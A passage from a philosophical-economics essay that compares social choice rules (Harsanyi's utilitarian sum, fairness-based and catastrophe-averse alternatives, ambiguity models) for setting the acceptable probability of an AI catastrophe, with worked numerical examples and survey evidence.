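Mogensen doubts that respect for people's attitudes to risk leads to Pettigrew's rule, which adds up everyone's welfare in each outcome and then applies a shared risk function to the totals. In the case of Afryea and Beom-seok, the rule makes E and F equally good, whatever their attitudes to risk. In Mogensen's view, someone who chose E while knowing that both of them wanted F would be substituting their own judgement for that of the people they were trying to help. A respectful chooser would work out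 the risk-weighted value of each gamble for each person and then combine the results, which favours F.

Pettigrew replied that we have to justify only our choice of risk function to the people affected, since evidence settles the probabilities and moral theory settles the value of the outcomes. Mogensen finds this unpersuasive, because appealing to the pair's shared risk function would defend E and F equally well. A total utilitarian cannot switch to Mogensen's method either, because E and F have the same total on every ticket, so someone who cares only about how good outcomes are has no reason to prefer F.

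Mogensen's method also fails when a choice affects who will exist. A person who is never born has no welfare in that outcome, so their risk-weighted expected welfare is undefined, and so is any sum that includes it. Some philosophers give non-existence a welfare of zero, but Mogensen finds it "incredible" that people who don't exist could have any welfare level. We could include only people who will exist whatever happens, but respecting people's attitudes to risk would then have little bearing on the distant future.

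Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, go further and question whether we need to consider other people's attitudes to risk. For future people, they also appeal to the non-identity problem. Many choices that make the future better or worse also change who is born, so people in the worse future could not have had better lives if we had chosen differently. This makes it hard to say that we wronged them by taking too much risk on their behalf. They conclude that we should not work to hasten extinction.

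People alive today exist whether or not society deploys the AI, so Mogensen's method applies to them. If a catastrophe would kill everyone and they all have the same risk function, his method and Pettigrew's give the same result, because the worst state is the same for everybody. If everyone has r(p) = p², either method lowers a social cutoff from 35% to 19%.

The methods give different results only if people's risk functions differ. Suppose everyone has utilities of 0.65 and 1 and an equal stake, and half have r(p) = p and half r(p) = p². Adding up their risk-weighted utilities gives a social cutoff of 25.5%. Pettigrew's rule gives extra weight to the more cautious half. If their risk function counts three times as much as the others', the cutoff falls to 22%. For the people now alive, respecting attitudes to risk therefore supports a stricter limit on this kind of AI risk, as long as they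 have good reason to give the worst outcome more weight than its probability.

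## Must society itself obey expected utility theory?

Harsanyi's second premise requires society, as well as its members, to obey the vNM axioms. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that a society that cares about fairness should break one of them, the independence axiom, even if every member obeys it. Epstein and Segal (1992) describe his example in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*. A government has one indivisible good, say a donated kidney, and two identical people need it. The outcome is (1, 0) if the first person gets the kidney and (0, 1) if the second does.

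Society is indifferent between these outcomes. By the independence axiom, it must stay indifferent if we mix each, half and half, with (1, 0). The first mixture gives the first person the kidney for certain, and the second is a fair coin toss. So society must be indifferent between tossing a coin and handing the kidney to the first person. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second person a "fair shake".

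Courts have sometimes agreed. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman called Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial held that the crew should have drawn lots, partly because lots guard against "partiality and oppression". An expected-utility maximiser can accept that reason, since a crew that chooses freely will tend to save its friends. Diamond's claim is stronger, because it implies that the toss is better even if the person deciding is perfectly honest.

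A society that keeps ex ante Pareto and prefers the toss has to give up statewise dominance as well as independence. Whichever way the coin lands, one person gets the kidney and the other doesn't, which is just as good as (1, 0). Statewise dominance therefore requires society to be indifferent between the toss and (1, 0), as Mongin and Pivato point out. According to Cibinel, ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance already imply, under weak assumptions, that society ranks policies by a sum of people's utilities.

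### A preference for equal chances

Epstein and Segal worked out what such a society could look like. Its members still obey the vNM axioms, and society still satisfies strict Pareto and continuity, but two other axioms replace independence. The first is *randomisation preference*. If society is indifferent between two options, and some members prefer one while others prefer the other, society must strictly prefer a fair coin toss between the options to either of them. Independence would require indifference. The second is *mixture symmetry*, which is weaker than independence. If society is indifferent between two options, it must also be indifferent between a lottery that gives them probabilities of ¾ and ¼ and one with the probabilities reversed. Preferring one of these lotteries would show a bias towards the people it favours.

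These axioms hold exactly when social value is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities that increases with each person's utility and favours mixtures. For two people who count equally, Epstein and Segal's main example is

W = λ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the expected utilities and λ (lambda) is at least 0 and below 1. In Diamond's case with λ = ½, handing over the kidney scores 0.5, a lottery that gives one person a two-thirds chance scores 0.72, and a fair toss scores 0.75. At λ = 1 the formula becomes (u₁ + u₂)², which ranks options as Harsanyi's sum does. At λ = 0 it ranks them by the product of the two expected utilities.

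The quadratic form comes from mixture symmetry. If u and v are two lists of expected utilities, then for any quadratic W

W(αu + (1 − α)v) − W((1 − α)u + αv) = (2α − 1)[W(u) − W(v)],

so two lists that are equally good stay equally good when their probabilities change places. Without mixture symmetry many other functions would do. Adding the square roots of expected utilities, for example, satisfies randomisation preference but not mixture symmetry.

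### How equality changes the cutoff

Let A have S = 0.5 and G = 1, and let B have S = 0.9 and G = 0.95, on a common scale where death is 0. A's own cutoff is 50% and B's is 5.3%. Summing their expected utilities with equal weights gives a social cutoff of 1 − 1.4/1.95 = 28.2%. If society instead sums the square roots of their expected utilities, the status quo is worth √0.5 + √0.9 = 1.656 and deployment is worth √(1 − δ) × (√1 + √0.95) = 1.975√(1 − δ). The two are equal at δ = 29.7%.

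So a concern for equality leads this society to accept slightly more risk. At a risk of 29%, deployment raises A's expected utility from 0.50 to 0.71 and lowers B's from 0.90 to 0.67. The total falls a little, but A starts out worse off, and the square roots give A's gain more weight.

The effect reverses if the better-off person gains more. Suppose A's good outcome is worth 0.55 and B's is worth 1.4. The totals are the same as before, so the sum gives the same cutoff.

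| Social value | Worse-off person gains more | Better-off person gains more |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| Sum of square roots | 29.7% | 26.0% |
| Product (λ = 0) | 31.2% | 23.6% |

These differences are small compared with the effect of the choice of scale for people's utilities, which changed the three citizens' cutoff more than fourfold.

Epstein and Segal's example makes even less difference in a large society. They show that, for n people, it ranks options by the square of average expected utility, minus K times the variance across people, where K = (1 − λ)/(n − 1 + λ). For two people, K can be as high as 1. For a million people, half like the original A and half like the original B, K is at most about one in a million, and the cutoff returns to 28.2%. Epstein and Segal would let λ depend on the size of the population, but keeping K at 1 would require a λ far below zero. Extra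 utility for anyone with more than twice the average would then make society worse off, which violates strict Pareto. The square-root rule doesn't have this problem, and it gives a cutoff of 29.7% for a population of any size split equally between the two kinds of people.

### Harsanyi's answer

Harsanyi replied to Diamond in a 1975 article, arguing that welfare economists have no special exemption from the ordinary standards of rational choice. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), he calls the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence, an "absolutely compelling" requirement for serious policy decisions. Mongin and Pivato agree with Sen that this begs the question, since Diamond's example is meant to test whether the standards of rational choice apply to society.

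Harsanyi also gave a better argument in the 1975 article. He asked why a lottery run by officials should be any fairer than the natural lottery that has already determined people's genes, talents and accidents of life. If the second person in Diamond's example was as likely as the first to be born in the first person's place, perhaps they have already had a fair chance.

Epstein and Segal accept that nature's lottery can count, and argue that this supports their view. Suppose transplants were free and safe, and someone's kidney failed. Society could do nothing, or it could pick a healthy person at random and force the two to exchange kidneys. Harsanyi's sum is the same under both policies. A society that prefers equal chances can hold that everyone already faced the same risk of kidney failure, so a second lottery would take a kidney from the healthy person, who now has a better claim to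 it.

This defence depends on when society starts counting chances. Epstein and Segal consider a country that must send one of two people to war, one with green eyes and one with blue. Drawing lots seems fair, but always drafting the green-eyed person is also a lottery if we count from before birth, when nobody had an eye colour. Their axioms do not determine the starting point. If it is early enough, almost any inequality between rich and poor countries results from a fair draw, and nobody could complain of unfairness if an AI widened it.

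### After the coin has landed

A society that prefers tossing a coin to handing over the kidney seems to have to keep tossing forever. Once someone wins the toss, society again faces a choice between handing over the kidney and tossing a coin, so it should toss again. A society that obeys independence avoids this, because it has no reason to change its plan when part of the uncertainty is resolved.

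Epstein and Segal's solution is to let society's choices depend on the chances people had earlier. In their example, society has one unit of health and two units of money to allocate between two people. The health adds 10 to the utility of whoever gets it. One unit of money adds 2 to a person's utility, and two units add 3. A society that maximises the product of expected utilities should toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. But if it maximised the product afresh after the toss, it would give all the money to the loser, because 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2.

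A society that remembers the toss averages each person's utility with what they would have had if the coin had landed the other way. That was 2 for the first person and 12 for the second. The original plan then scores 7 × 7 = 49, and giving all the money to the loser scores 6 × 7.5 = 45, so society keeps to its plan. With a quadratic function, the updated ranking satisfies the same axioms as the old one.

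A society that remembers is therefore not inconsistent, but remembering has a drawback. Return to the original A and B, and suppose that a year before the decision about the AI there is an even chance of a medical breakthrough that would raise A's utility to 1, leave B's at 0.9 and make the AI unnecessary. Planning ahead with square roots, society would set a cutoff of 28.5% for the case in which the breakthrough fails, since A's chance of a cure already makes A less badly off. If the breakthrough does fail and society recalculates, the cutoff is 29.7%. At a risk of 29%, society would therefore plan to refuse the AI but deploy it after recalculating. Epstein and Segal's method would hold society to the refusal, even though A had only a chance of a cure and didn't get one. Using the sum, the cutoff is 28.2% at both times.

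### Unfairness as part of the outcome

John Broome's reply to Diamond keeps the independence axiom but redescribes the outcomes. If the first person gets the kidney without a toss, the second person goes without it and is also treated unfairly. If this unfairness lowers the second person's utility by 0.2, total utility is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 without a toss and 1 with one, however it lands, so adding up utilities favours the toss. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, finds this acceptable because having had a chance of winning is a fact about one person, so it can count in that person's utility.

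Such outcomes are hard to fit into the theorem. The vNM axioms require society to rank every lottery over the outcomes, including one that delivers "the first person wins after a fair toss" with certainty. No such lottery can exist, since a toss with a certain result isn't fair. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (2023) accepts that Diamond's point calls for careful descriptions of outcomes, but leaves open whether any description can accommodate it without contradiction. Independence may also become empty if a defender can explain away every violation by adding something new to the outcomes.

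B might object to bearing a risk of AI catastrophe that is taken mostly for A's benefit. If society subtracts 0.1 from B's utility for this, whether or not the catastrophe happens, the social cutoff falls from 28.2% to 1 − 1.5/1.95 = 23.1%. Epstein and Segal's approach raised the cutoff for the same two people because it measures fairness by how well off they expect to be, not by who imposes a risk on whom.

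### A danger that everyone shares

Diamond's example needs a winner and a loser, but a catastrophe that kills everyone leaves no winner. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's view that people with equal claims are treated fairly if they all get the same amount of a good, even if they get "none at all". Extinction would be terrible for reasons other than unfairness.

If everyone has S = 0.65 and G = 1, the cutoff is 35% whether society maximizes the sum of expected utilities, the sum of their square roots, or their product. Deployment multiplies the value of each person's good outcome by the same factor, 1 − δ, so a higher risk of catastrophe doesn't change the ratio between any two people's expected utilities. The objection therefore changes the cutoff only if people are unequal in the status quo or in the good outcome.

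When people disagree about deployment, however, a preference for randomisation can oddly make society prefer a coin toss to either deploying or holding back. Under the product rule, this must happen for the original A and B at a risk of 31.2%, where A wants to deploy, B does not, and their society is indifferent between deploying and holding back. For any risk between 27.6% and 34.5%, some lottery between these options is better than either. At 30%, the best lottery deploys with a probability of about two-thirds, which exposes everyone to an overall risk of 20%. If society can hold such lotteries, it no longer has a single cutoff for acceptable risk.

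In theory this is a compromise between A and B. But if the lottery favours deployment, B faces the full 30%, and the fact that the result might have been different is little comfort. Even where a coin toss is clearly fair, fairness does not always settle what we should do. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that we should save the five without a toss.

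### When the dangers and benefits are unequal

The objection is stronger when harms fall on only some groups. Suppose an AI system will benefit two equally large groups, but an accident at the plant where it runs would kill everyone in the group that lives nearby. Each person has S = 0.65 and G = 1, and δ is now the probability of this accident. If everyone knows that the plant will be near the first group, the sum allows a risk of up to 70%, because 0.3 + 1 = 0.65 + 0.65. It allows the same risk if the government chooses the site by lot. The square-root rule also allows 70% if the site is chosen by lot, but if the first group bears all the risk, it allows only 62.5% and the product allows only 57.8%.

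Unequal benefits matter in the same way, as the table of cutoffs showed. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) argue in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* that most applied welfare analysis rests on Harsanyi's sum and may overlook such considerations.

But a society that looks only at expected utilities can miss inequality that is certain to come. Fleurbaey imagines a change in climate that will either help the far north and south at the expense of the tropics, or do the reverse. Each result is much worse than no change, yet under a rule based only on expected utilities, the change counts as harmless if nobody's expected utility falls. Suppose, similarly, that two countries each have a utility of 0.5, and an AI would raise one of them to 0.9 and lower the other to 0.2, with equal chances of either. Each country's expected utility would rise to 0.55, so the square-root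 rule favors the AI. But applied to the final utilities, the same rule gives 1.40 whichever country wins, compared with 1.41 for the status quo, so society would be choosing an option it is sure to regret.

A society that maximizes Harsanyi's sum would also approve this AI, but without the regret, since a total of 1.1 is better than 1.0 whichever country wins. Its judgment stays consistent because the sum ignores how the total is divided. Harsanyi thought that anyone who finds the sum insufficiently egalitarian should give up the Pareto premise and keep expected utility for society. Such a society could apply its preference for equality to the results themselves and reject this AI, even though both countries want it.

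## Is a chance that everyone dies worse than the certain death of some?

People who think Harsanyi's sum gives too little weight to disasters that kill everyone at once can also give up the Pareto premise, as he advised egalitarians to do. Suppose two AI systems bring the same benefits. One has a 10% chance of killing everybody and a 90% chance of killing nobody. The other will certainly kill 10% of the population, picked at random. If people care only about their own survival, and life is worth 1 and death 0, each person's expected utility is 0.9 with either system. Everyone is indifferent between the two, so by Pareto indifference society must be too.

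By Harsanyi's sum, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no better or worse than a separate 10% risk of death for each person. In a population of a million, the separate risks would kill about 100,000 people, give or take a few hundred. The sum depends on how likely each person is to die, not on whether they die together. Jones acknowledges in his working paper that his model has this feature. He adds that many people instinctively see the two kinds of risk as different, which could justify lower cutoffs than his.

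A society that follows this instinct has to give up ex ante Pareto. Suppose it strictly prefers the sure loss. If its preferences are continuous, it will still prefer the sure loss when the risk in the shared gamble falls slightly, say to 9.9%. Society would then prefer the sure loss even though every member prefers the gamble and they all agree on the probabilities. Dropping the independence axiom, as Diamond recommends on grounds of fairness, doesn't remove this conflict. In Epstein and Segal's model, which drops the axiom, social preferences still depend only on each person's expected utility, so society is indifferent between the original two systems.

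### Two ways to break the tie

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines catastrophe aversion as a preference for the less spread-out of two distributions of deaths with the same expected number. In this literature, a catastrophe is any event that kills many people together, not only extinction. A simple way to make society catastrophe-averse is to apply a concave function, such as the square root, to average utility in each outcome.

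If everyone in the deployment gamble has S = 0.9 and G = 1, each person's cutoff is 10%. The status quo is now worth √0.9 = 0.949 to society, and deployment is worth (1 − δ)√1 + δ√0 = 1 − δ. The social cutoff is therefore 1 − 0.949 = 5.1%. Using total utility instead of the average doesn't change the cutoff, because it multiplies both values by the same number. Between the two AI systems, this society prefers the sure loss, by 0.949 to 0.9. It would accept the certain death of up to 19% of its members to avoid a 10% chance of extinction, because √0.81 = 0.9.

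Fleurbaey proposes a criterion, published in its final form in 2010, that breaks the tie the other way. It uses the equally distributed equivalent of an outcome, which is the level of utility that would be just as good for society if everybody had it. If society's aversion to inequality takes the form of square roots, the equivalent is

e = [(√u₁ + … + √uₙ)/n]².

The value of e equals average utility when everyone is equally well off, and is lower otherwise. After the sure loss, average utility is 0.9 but e is 0.9² = 0.81. Society chooses the option with the highest expected e. In the shared gamble, e is 1 if everyone lives and 0 if everyone dies, so its expected value is 0.9 and society prefers the gamble to the sure loss. It would accept up to a 19% chance of extinction to avoid losing a tenth of its members for certain. In the deployment gamble, everyone ends up equally well off whatever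 happens, so society compares 0.9 with 1 − δ and has the same 10% cutoff as its members.

Fleurbaey derives the criterion from statewise dominance and two restricted versions of the Pareto principle, one for options without risk and one for risks in which everyone shares the same fate. In any lottery, the result in each state can be replaced by its equally distributed equivalent. The new result is just as good in every state, so by dominance the new lottery is just as good as the old one. Everyone now shares the same fate, so the second Pareto principle requires society to follow the members' expected utility, which is the expected value of e. The derivation doesn't assume that society obeys the independence axiom.

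A more familiar egalitarian rule takes the square root of each person's final utility and averages the results, without converting the average back. The table compares all four rules for the society with S = 0.9 and G = 1. The last column is for an AI that is certain to kill a share of people, chosen at random, and give the survivors the good outcome.

| Social value of an outcome | Highest acceptable chance that everyone dies | Highest acceptable share of certain deaths |
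|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 10% | 10% |
| Square root of the average | 5.1% | 10% |
| Average of the square roots | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Equally distributed equivalent | 10% | 5.1% |

Each member would accept 10% in both columns, so wherever the table has 5.1%, society will sometimes refuse what everyone wants. The average of the square roots is stricter in both columns but still makes the shared gamble and the sure loss equally bad. A low cutoff for extinction therefore doesn't by itself show that a society minds people dying together, because the society may only be more averse to risk than its members are.

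Fleurbaey also applies his criterion to an accident that threatens two people with a 50% chance of death each. In a society of ten, with the same square roots, the expected loss is 0.19 if exactly one of them is certain to die, 0.185 if their risks are independent, and 0.18 if they live or die together. He finds it especially intuitive that an accident with a guaranteed victim should be the worst. He concedes that the ranking of the other two is less intuitive, but attributes this to an "illusion" of catastrophe avoidance, in which people imagine that a disaster for one generation also endangers later ones, although his population already includes everyone who matters. An AI that killed everyone really would prevent later lives from beginning, but that is a reason to count more people rather than to take square roots.

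### Spreading risk or avoiding disasters

The two departures from Harsanyi's sum pull against each other, and the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved a general version of the conflict in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). Suppose that two people have independent risks p and q of dying. Both die with probability pq, and exactly one dies with probability p + q − 2pq. If one death costs society L₁ and two deaths cost L₂, the expected cost is

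(p + q)L₁ + pq(L₂ − 2L₁).

Suppose society replaces risks of 20% and 0% for two people with independent risks of 10% each. The expected number of deaths stays the same, but the chance that both people die, pq, rises from 0 to 1%. Society gains from sharing the risk equally only if two deaths together are less than twice as bad as one (L₂ < 2L₁), whereas catastrophe aversion requires them to be more than twice as bad. Keeney showed that any utility function over the number of deaths that favours equal risks must be risk-prone, which means it favours a wider spread of possible death tolls.

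His proof assumes independent risks, and *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* points out that this limits its relevance to real catastrophes. If society instead holds a single lottery with a 10% chance of killing the first person, a 10% chance of killing the second and an 80% chance of killing neither, the risks are equal and the two never die together. In the deployment gamble everyone faces the same risk from the start, so fairness and catastrophe aversion don't conflict, but they may once society looks for ways to reduce the danger. Suppose developers could remove a 10% risk of extinction by first running the AI in an isolated region, where it would certainly kill the 10% of the population who live there. The square root of average utility favours doing so equally whether a fair lottery or an accident of birth put those people there.

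### Catastrophe aversion and the discount rate

Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, restrict the Pareto principle differently from Fleurbaey. They keep it for independent risks and let society form its own view of correlated ones. They also assume that society maximises expected utility, treats all generations alike and ignores how well off the dead were. For two people, social value must then be

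u₁ + u₂ − εu₁u₂,

where ε is a constant. For more people it is [1 − (1 − εu₁)(1 − εu₂)…]/ε, and as ε approaches 0 it becomes Harsanyi's sum. When risks are independent, the expected value of u₁u₂ is the product of the two expected utilities, so society goes only by what each person can expect. When risks are correlated this no longer holds. With ε = 0.5, two lives are worth 1.5 and one life is worth 1. An even chance that both people live or both die is worth 0.75, less than the certain survival of exactly one. If the two are the last two generations, such a society would rather give up the last generation for certain than give both an even chance of existing. A negative ε reverses the preference.

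Bommier and Zuber wanted to explain why a society that treats generations equally might still discount the future. Economists commonly use discount rates of 1 to 5% a year, and one defence of these rates is that the world might end. But an annual risk of 5% means a more than even chance of extinction within 14 years, which few people believe. In their model each generation lives for one period and has the same utility u, and the world ends with probability p in each period. The discount rate is then

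p + (1 − p)εu.

If p is 0.1% and εu is 2%, the rate is 2.1%, and it stays close to 2% however small p becomes. A catastrophe-averse society most fears a history in which only a few generations live and they sacrifice for descendants who never exist. A smaller p makes this history less likely, but it also means that an early end would cut off more generations. Aversion to extinction therefore leads this society to leave less to later generations than it would if it maximized Harsanyi's sum.

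The formula can also give extreme results when each u belongs to a person instead of a generation. For a hundred people with S = 0.9 and G = 1, an ε of only 0.05 lowers the social cutoff from 10% to 0.4%, and larger populations lower it further. The square root of average utility gives a cutoff of 5.1% for any population size. Bommier and Zuber do not say whether society should be catastrophe-averse, and their result holds for either sign of ε as long as the expected values are finite.

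### What people choose

Surveys give little support to the idea that the public is catastrophe-averse. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of choices involving deaths. Thirteen show a preference for the more spread-out risk, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman posed a well-known question that resembles the choice between a sure loss and a shared gamble. A disease threatens 600 people. One programme leaves exactly 400 of them to die, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the question described the outcomes as deaths, 22% of people chose the certain outcome. When it described them as lives saved, 72% did. The political scientist James Druckman later mentioned both deaths and lives saved, and 43% chose the certain outcome.

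A 1982 note by Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, also called *Equity and Public Risk*, tested Keeney's conflict directly. They asked 118 people whether society should sacrifice one unidentified person so that 99 others survive, or let all 100 face independent 1% risks of death. Of the 118, 100 approved the sacrifice. When Keller and Sarin repeated the experiment with 53 people, 42 preferred the independent risks. The two results conflict, and both are weak evidence about attitudes to extinction, because the independent risks have a 26% chance of killing two or more people and almost no chance of killing all 100.

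Some of the evidence that people accept catastrophic risks actually reflects their concern for fairness. Keller and Sarin also asked 53 people how to share a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses leave everyone with a 10% risk of death, while giving all the serum to the 50 northerners leaves them with a 5% risk and the southerners with 15%. All but one participant chose equal doses. That option is slightly more catastrophic, since the standard deviation of the number of deaths is 3.0 instead of 2.96, but surely nobody noticed the difference. The participants' answers about which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly.

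The London Underground study by Jones-Lee and Loomes avoids this problem by asking about the size of accidents. Of its 222 participants, 20% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Attitudes also depend on the type of hazard. Rheinberger's experiment on road accidents implies that people regard an accident that kills 100 people as only about 48 times as bad as one that kills one person. A study of power generation by Itaoka and colleagues found clear catastrophe aversion towards nuclear accidents, which are rarer and harder for individuals to control. An AI disaster probably resembles a nuclear accident more than a road accident.

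These choices are all hypothetical, and most involve fewer than a thousand deaths. Rheinberger and Treich also discuss "psychophysical numbing", the tendency to react less to each further death as the number grows. If numbing explains the results, people may have failed to imagine large losses rather than carefully judged that such losses matter less. Bommier and Zuber mention evidence, quoted by Keeney, that many people would want to avoid catastrophe when the end of the world is at stake.

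Part of the instinct may also come from effects that the comparison leaves out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that losing 200 million Americans would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200. Harsanyi's sum can give the same result, since a loss on that scale would ruin the lives of the survivors. But extinction leaves no survivors, so counting this harm makes the sure loss worse. If the death of a tenth of the population damaged the economy enough to lower each survivor's utility from 1 to 0.95, the sure loss would be worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the shared gamble would rank higher by Harsanyi's sum.

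Several European countries nevertheless regulate industrial hazards with limits that can be catastrophe-averse. They set a maximum frequency for accidents that kill at least a given number of people, and the maximum falls as the number rises. If an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be a hundred times rarer, the regulator gives large accidents more weight than their expected deaths alone would. Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits lack a good theoretical foundation.

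### May society overrule people who all want to gamble?

Fleurbaey defends overruling unanimous preferences by asking what people would want if they knew more. Suppose an AI will certainly kill a random 9% of the population and raise the survivors' utility from 0.9 to 1. Everyone's expected utility rises from 0.9 to 0.91, so everyone wants it deployed. But if society averages the square roots of people's utilities, the equally distributed equivalent falls from 0.9 to 0.91² = 0.83, so society refuses. Society already knows everything about the outcome except who will die, and an impartial judge doesn't need to know that. People agree to the deployment only because they don't know whether they will be among the 9%. If they knew, the victims would object, and Fleurbaey gives the victims' informed preferences priority over everyone's uninformed ones.

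This defence does not extend to catastrophe aversion. When an AI will kill either everyone or nobody, society knows no more than its members about the outcome. Better information would not make them disagree either, since all would want the AI if they knew it was safe and reject it if they knew it was deadly. A society that refuses a 7% risk of extinction when everyone would accept 10% is more cautious on their behalf than they are. Fleurbaey calls this paternalism and doubts that a concern for equality can justify it when no inequality can arise.

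His own criterion is open to the same charge. The members know as well as society does that 9% of them will die, and they still want the AI. Refusing it gives every member a worse prospect for the sake of victims whom nobody can yet identify. With square roots, society counts each certain death roughly twice when the share x of deaths is small, because (1 − x)² is then about 1 − 2x. It would reject a new road network certain to kill a few users unless the benefits were about twice what the users themselves would require. A milder aversion to inequality would reduce the factor of two but not remove the conflict.

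The economists Peter Hammond and Serge-Christophe Kolm suggest a different reason to follow people's preferences, which is that people have a right to take risks and can be held responsible for the consequences. Fleurbaey replies that people are responsible for their decisions but not for their luck, so society should still care about those who turn out to be unlucky. This is a good reason to compensate losers who survive but a weaker reason to forbid the gamble, because preventing people from taking risks may leave them equal but worse off. Fleurbaey himself distinguishes evaluating an outcome from banning the choice that led to it.

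A harder problem for Fleurbaey concerns people whom a decision doesn't affect. Suppose society must also follow the preferences of a group whose members all take the same risk while everyone else's situation stays fixed. He proves that this requirement and statewise dominance together once again commit society to a weighted sum of expected utilities, which rules out any aversion to inequality. He can't dismiss the group's preferences as uninformed, because nobody knows the final distribution in this case.

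The people whose situation is most clearly fixed are the dead. If society counts as many past people as living ones, and each had a utility of 0.5, the equally distributed equivalent gives a cutoff of 7.1% for the deployment gamble instead of 10%. Fleurbaey finds some sense in this, since it makes the living more careful about risks that could leave them worse off than their ancestors. *Fair management of social risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2016) reaches a similar result: the amount society should pay to prevent a catastrophe can exceed the utilitarian amount if the catastrophe would leave people worse off than the present generation, and can be lower if it would not. Leaving out the dead restores the 10% cutoff, but society's evaluation then depends on when it is made. Fleurbaey regards this as a deep failure of rationality, but thinks it is unlikely to cause much trouble in practice.

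## What if nobody knows the probability of catastrophe?

So far we have assumed that everyone knows the probability of catastrophe, but nobody knows it for AI. Estimates run from about 3% among Metaculus forecasters to as much as 25% among heads of AI companies. The three citizens with cutoffs of 35%, 4.9% and 1.9% have a social cutoff of 13.9% if G = 1 for each of them. They should deploy the AI if the true probability is 3%, but not if it is 25%.

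### People with different probabilities

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a theory of choice for cases where nobody supplies the probabilities. In his theory, an option assigns a result to each possible state of the world, such as "the AI is deadly" or "the AI is safe". People whose preferences among options satisfy Savage's axioms choose as if they gave each state a probability and each result a utility, and maximised expected utility. Two people can satisfy the axioms and still have different probabilities for the same states.

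Harsanyi's theorem does not extend to such people. Mongin and Pivato describe an impossibility result that Philippe Mongin proved in 1995. Suppose that two people and their society all satisfy Savage's axioms, that society satisfies ex ante Pareto, and that the two people rank at least one pair of options the same way. If the two people's utility functions differ by more than a change of scale, they must have identical probabilities.

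We can sketch the proof by counting terms. Take two states, and an option with the result x₁ in the first and x₂ in the second. Society's value for the option has two terms,

q₁Z(x₁) + q₂Z(x₂),

where q₁ and q₂ are its probabilities and Z is its utility function. Pareto indifference makes this equal, up to a constant, to a weighted sum of the members' values. If the members have weights a and b, probabilities p and r, and utility functions U and V, that sum has four terms:

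ap₁U(x₁) + ap₂U(x₂) + br₁V(x₁) + br₂V(x₂).

The two expressions have to match for every x₁ and x₂, so the four terms must reduce to two. Giving one person zero weight would remove two terms, but strict Pareto rules that out. Otherwise the terms have to combine in pairs. If p and r are the same, each state's probability multiplies aU + bV, which is Harsanyi's sum. If U and V are the same, society can average the two people's probabilities. If both the probabilities and the utilities differ, the terms do not combine.

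The usual response is that some unanimous preferences do not deserve respect. Hayashi and Lombardi (2016), in *Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs*, repeat an example from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler in which Amy and Bob both want to fight a duel because each expects to win. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing is worth −20, and each is 80% sure of winning. Each then expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, although their combined payoff will be −10 whoever wins. Mongin called this spurious unanimity. Two countries could likewise agree to an AI race because each expects to win. At least one of them must be badly wrong about the odds, which gives society a good reason to ignore their agreement.

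### People who share the same vague evidence

Suppose the three citizens have read the same reports and agree that the evidence is compatible with any probability of catastrophe from 1% to 20%. They still face an obstacle, a kind of uncertainty that economists call ambiguity and that many people dislike. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this preference, because red and black cannot both have a less than even chance. People who dislike ambiguity are cautious because they don't know the odds, which differs from the risk avoidance Buchak describes, where people are cautious even when the odds are known.

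In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a simple rule for such people, called maxmin expected utility. A person calculates an option's expected utility for every probability in the set and values the option at the lowest of these values. The table shows the three citizens' expected utilities.

| Citizen's cutoff | Status quo | Deployment if δ = 1% | Deployment if δ = 10.5% | Deployment if δ = 20% |
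|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.650 | 0.990 | 0.895 | 0.800 |
| 4.9% | 0.951 | 0.990 | 0.895 | 0.800 |
| 1.9% | 0.981 | 0.990 | 0.895 | 0.800 |
| Total | 2.582 | 2.970 | 2.685 | 2.400 |

At the midpoint of the range, 10.5%, the sum favours deployment, although two of the three citizens would refuse. Under maxmin, every citizen evaluates deployment as if the probability of catastrophe were 20%, and the sum favours the status quo.

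Maxmin depends only on the worst end of the range. This society would refuse just as firmly if the range were 19 to 20%, and it would deploy if the upper end fell to 13%. Whoever decides which estimates are plausible therefore strongly influences the result. In 1951, the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a less extreme rule that gives weight α to the worst case and 1 − α to the best. Deployment is then as good as at a known risk of 1% + 19% × α, so the society refuses if α is above 0.68.

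The smooth model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005, also accounts for how plausible each probability is. A person calculates the expected utility under each candidate probability, applies a concave function φ to each result, averages these values weighted by plausibility, and converts the average back to a utility. Suppose 1% and 20% are equally plausible and φ(x) = −e^(−20x). Deployment is then as good as it would be at a known risk of 16.6%, so the three citizens refuse. If 1% is nine times as plausible as 20%, the equivalent risk falls to 9.4% and they deploy, though under maxmin they would still refuse. Increasing the 20 in φ brings the smooth model closer to maxmin.

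### Shared fears and opposite fears

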